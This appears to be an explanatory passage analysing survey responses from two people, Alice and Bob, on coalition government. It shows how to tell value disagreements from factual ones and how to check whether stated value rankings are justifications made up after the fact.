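Alice and Bob expect similar consequences and mention the same two values, but they rank them in opposite orders. They therefore most likely disagree because Alice cares more about giving everyone a say and Bob cares more about effective government. Their answers changed little after a month, so carelessness is an unlikely cause.

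If Alice and Bob had both put achievement first, but Alice had thought there was a 10% chance that governments would get less done and Bob a 90% chance, their dispute would have been mainly about facts. If Bob had given a rating of 6 when asked again, there might have been no lasting disagreement to explain.

The record also shows why perceived and cited values need separate rows. Bob sees an appeal to achievement in the argument, presumably because new ideas could help a government solve problems. But he cites achievement against the proposal, because he doubts that a coalition would put those ideas into practice. A researcher who saw only the label "achievement" might have guessed that someone who values effectiveness would agree with the argument.

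Bob's stated order could still be a justification he found afterwards. Researchers could check this by giving him a values questionnaire before he sees the argument. They could also show him good evidence that coalition governments get as much done as single-party ones. If he believed the evidence but still rated the argument 2, effectiveness probably wasn't his main reason for opposing it.
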